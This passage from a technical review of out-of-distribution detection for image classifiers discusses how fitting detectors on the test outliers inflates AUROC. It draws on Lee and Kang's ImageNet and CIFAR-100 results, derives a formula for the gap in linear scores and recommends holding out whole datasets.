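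Less inflation doesn't always mean a better detector. On ImageNet, the unsorted profile has more than twice the inflation of the sorted one but also the higher held-out AUROC, 90.11% against 88.94%. That order isn't very secure, because it reversed in two of the four combinations of fitting choices that Lee and Kang tried. On CIFAR-100, the sorted profile was ahead in all four. Held-out scores are therefore a better basis for choosing a detector than inflation, which measures how misleading the usual scores are.

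Lee and Kang compare pairs of equally good detectors to show that detector quality alone does not explain the size of the gap. Poor detectors might simply have larger and noisier gaps, and the fit to 13 random combinations of features reached only 69% on ImageNet even on the target. On CIFAR-100, a fit to four random combinations of the sorted profile has almost exactly the same held-out AUROC as the fit to the full unsorted profile, but its AUROC is inflated by 4.1 points instead of 16.8.

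*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence. Li, Lu and colleagues reduced the features of ImageNet networks to the directions along which the ID images and one outlier dataset vary most. They kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC on that dataset. Reducing the features this way raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On one vision transformer, they also tested the directions chosen for one outlier dataset on others. The directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar objects, made it clearly worse on textures and on the iNaturalist plants.

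For each outlier dataset, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of ID images and that dataset's images, then tested it on held-out images from the same dataset. They used its score as an approximate upper bound for any feature-based detector. This procedure is the same as the within protocol. Lee and Kang's results suggest that the bound is well above what one fixed detector achieves on outliers it has not seen, at least with a linear fit.

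### More fitting datasets help, up to a point

Adding outlier datasets to the fit reduces the inflation, which supports Cao and colleagues' suspicion. Lee and Kang varied the number of datasets the hold-out fit could use and averaged the results over all possible choices of datasets. For the unsorted profile on ImageNet, the inflation fell from 13.65 points with one fitting dataset to 8.33 with four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.93 points with one to 16.83 with five, and held-out AUROC rose from 67.02% to 76.12%.

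The inflation was still falling at the largest number of fitting datasets available, so these benchmarks can't show where it would level off. The sorted profile needs less varied fitting data. On ImageNet, its inflation was only 3.78 points with a single fitting dataset.

Larger datasets also have more influence on a pooled fit. SSB-hard supplies 56% of the study's ImageNet outliers, so it dominates any fit that includes it. Lee and Kang repeated the profile comparison with every dataset weighted equally, and the unsorted profile still had more inflation on every network.

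### A formula for linear scores

For linear scores, a short calculation shows what determines the inflation. Let the input to the fit be a vector with mean $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ for ID images and $\mu_t$ for outliers from dataset $t$, and suppose both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The displacement between them is $\Delta_t = \mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_t$. A linear score with weights $w$ separates the two groups by

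$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}},$$

which is the difference between their mean scores in standard deviations. If the scores follow Gaussian distributions, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The weights that make $d'$ largest are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$. Inserting them gives

$$d'_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\Delta_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_t} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert,$$

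where lengths and angles are measured with $\Sigma^{-1}$, as in the Mahalanobis distance. Under the hold-out protocol, the fit knows only the other datasets. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average displacement of those datasets, weighted by their size. On the target, these weights give

$$d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \frac{\bar\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_t}{\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t,$$

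where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the target's displacement and the average of the others. The difference is

$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

If the target differs from the ID data in the same direction as the other datasets do, the cosine is 1 and holding the target out does not reduce performance. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the held-out fit does no better than chance on the target.

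Lee and Kang's ImageNet averages illustrate the two factors. For the 13 summary numbers, the displacement has a length of 1.61 and the cosine is 0.891, so the predicted gap is 1.61 × (1 − 0.891), or about 0.18. The measured gap was 0.17. For 13 random combinations of features, the length is only 0.55 and the cosine is 0.403, so the predicted gap is 0.55 × (1 − 0.403), or about 0.33. The measured gap was 0.41. The random combinations have a larger gap despite their shorter displacement because the datasets differ from the ID data in very different directions. An exact match between predicted and measured gaps isn't expected, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products.

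By the formula, AUROC should fall from 87.2% to 84.5% for the summary numbers and from 65.1% to 56.2% for the random combinations. The measured AUROC fell from 92.1% to 90.2% and from 69.4% to 58.4%. The formula is more accurate for the size of the falls than for the AUROC values themselves, perhaps because outliers don't really have the same covariance as ID images.

The sorting experiment is consistent with this explanation. Two outlier datasets that lie near different classes, but at similar distances, have different displacements in the unsorted profile and nearly the same displacement after sorting. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.910 across all the inputs they tried that hide the classes, and 0.418 across those that reveal them.

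The $d'$ scale is also more reliable than AUROC for comparing strong fits, since AUROC can't rise above 100%. As Lee and Kang gave the linear fit more combinations of features, its inflation in AUROC peaked at 17.4 points with 128 combinations, then fell to 7.3 with the complete features because the within score reached its ceiling. On the $d'$ scale, the inflation kept growing, from 0.97 to 1.44.

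Lee and Kang compared the formula with measurements for 274 pairs of input and network on ImageNet. The predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973, and the measured gaps averaged about 0.9 times the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.984 among inputs that reveal the classes and 0.844 among inputs that hide them. Individual measurements ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the prediction. The smallest fits tended to lose more than predicted, and the largest fits tended to lose less.

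The formula applies only to linear scores, so it describes the small networks at best by analogy. It also doesn't explain why some inputs reveal more about the classes than others. Lee and Kang tested only ridge regression and one network architecture, on two benchmarks. They couldn't retrain the public ImageNet networks to measure random variation.

The formula is presented as a way to predict inflation without running the hold-out test. Using it saves computation but not data collection, because finding the angle requires images from the target and several other outlier datasets. Anyone who has those images can run the hold-out test, which takes one extra fit per dataset.

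### Which fits need a whole-dataset hold-out

A shared calibration set is usually adequate for choosing one or two constants. Lee and Kang's clearest evidence is for a single constant, but a two-parameter linear fit also did well. They fitted it to the two quantities in VarRatio on four ImageNet outlier datasets and tested it on the fifth. It averaged 89.35%, compared with 89.13% for VarRatio itself, so the fit transferred but was only slightly better than VarRatio alone.

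Detectors with three or more settings, such as VRA and PLF, lie between the cases that Lee and Kang tested, as does the full Mahalanobis detector with its layer weights. Each layer of the Mahalanobis detector contributes only the distance to the nearest class, so the fit can't learn which class that is. This doesn't guarantee that the fit will transfer. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the detector lost 20 points on one CIFAR-100 network when they tuned it on other datasets. Early layers may respond to how a dataset's images were resized or compressed, and the input step adds another setting.

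For any fit more complex than one or two constants, researchers should report the score on whole held-out datasets. With outliers from five sources, a researcher can fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until every source has been the test set once. The average of the five results estimates how well the detector will do on a new source of a similar kind, and the final detector can then be fitted on all five. Datasets made from the same source, such as shrunken and cropped LSUN images, have to be held out together.

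The result should also be compared with that of a detector that has no settings. On Lee and Kang's ImageNet networks, the linear fit to all features outperforms such a detector, so rich fits shouldn't be ruled out altogether.

Some tasks are easy enough for a rich fit to transfer almost perfectly. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained classifiers to separate photographs of the back of the eye from other medical images and reported an AUROC of 1.000 on external datasets. One of the classifiers relied largely on the round shape of the retina and the dark corners around it. These are traits of the ID images, so the classifier could work without recognising any particular set of outliers. But two of the four external datasets are also listed as training data, so only part of the test held out whole datasets.
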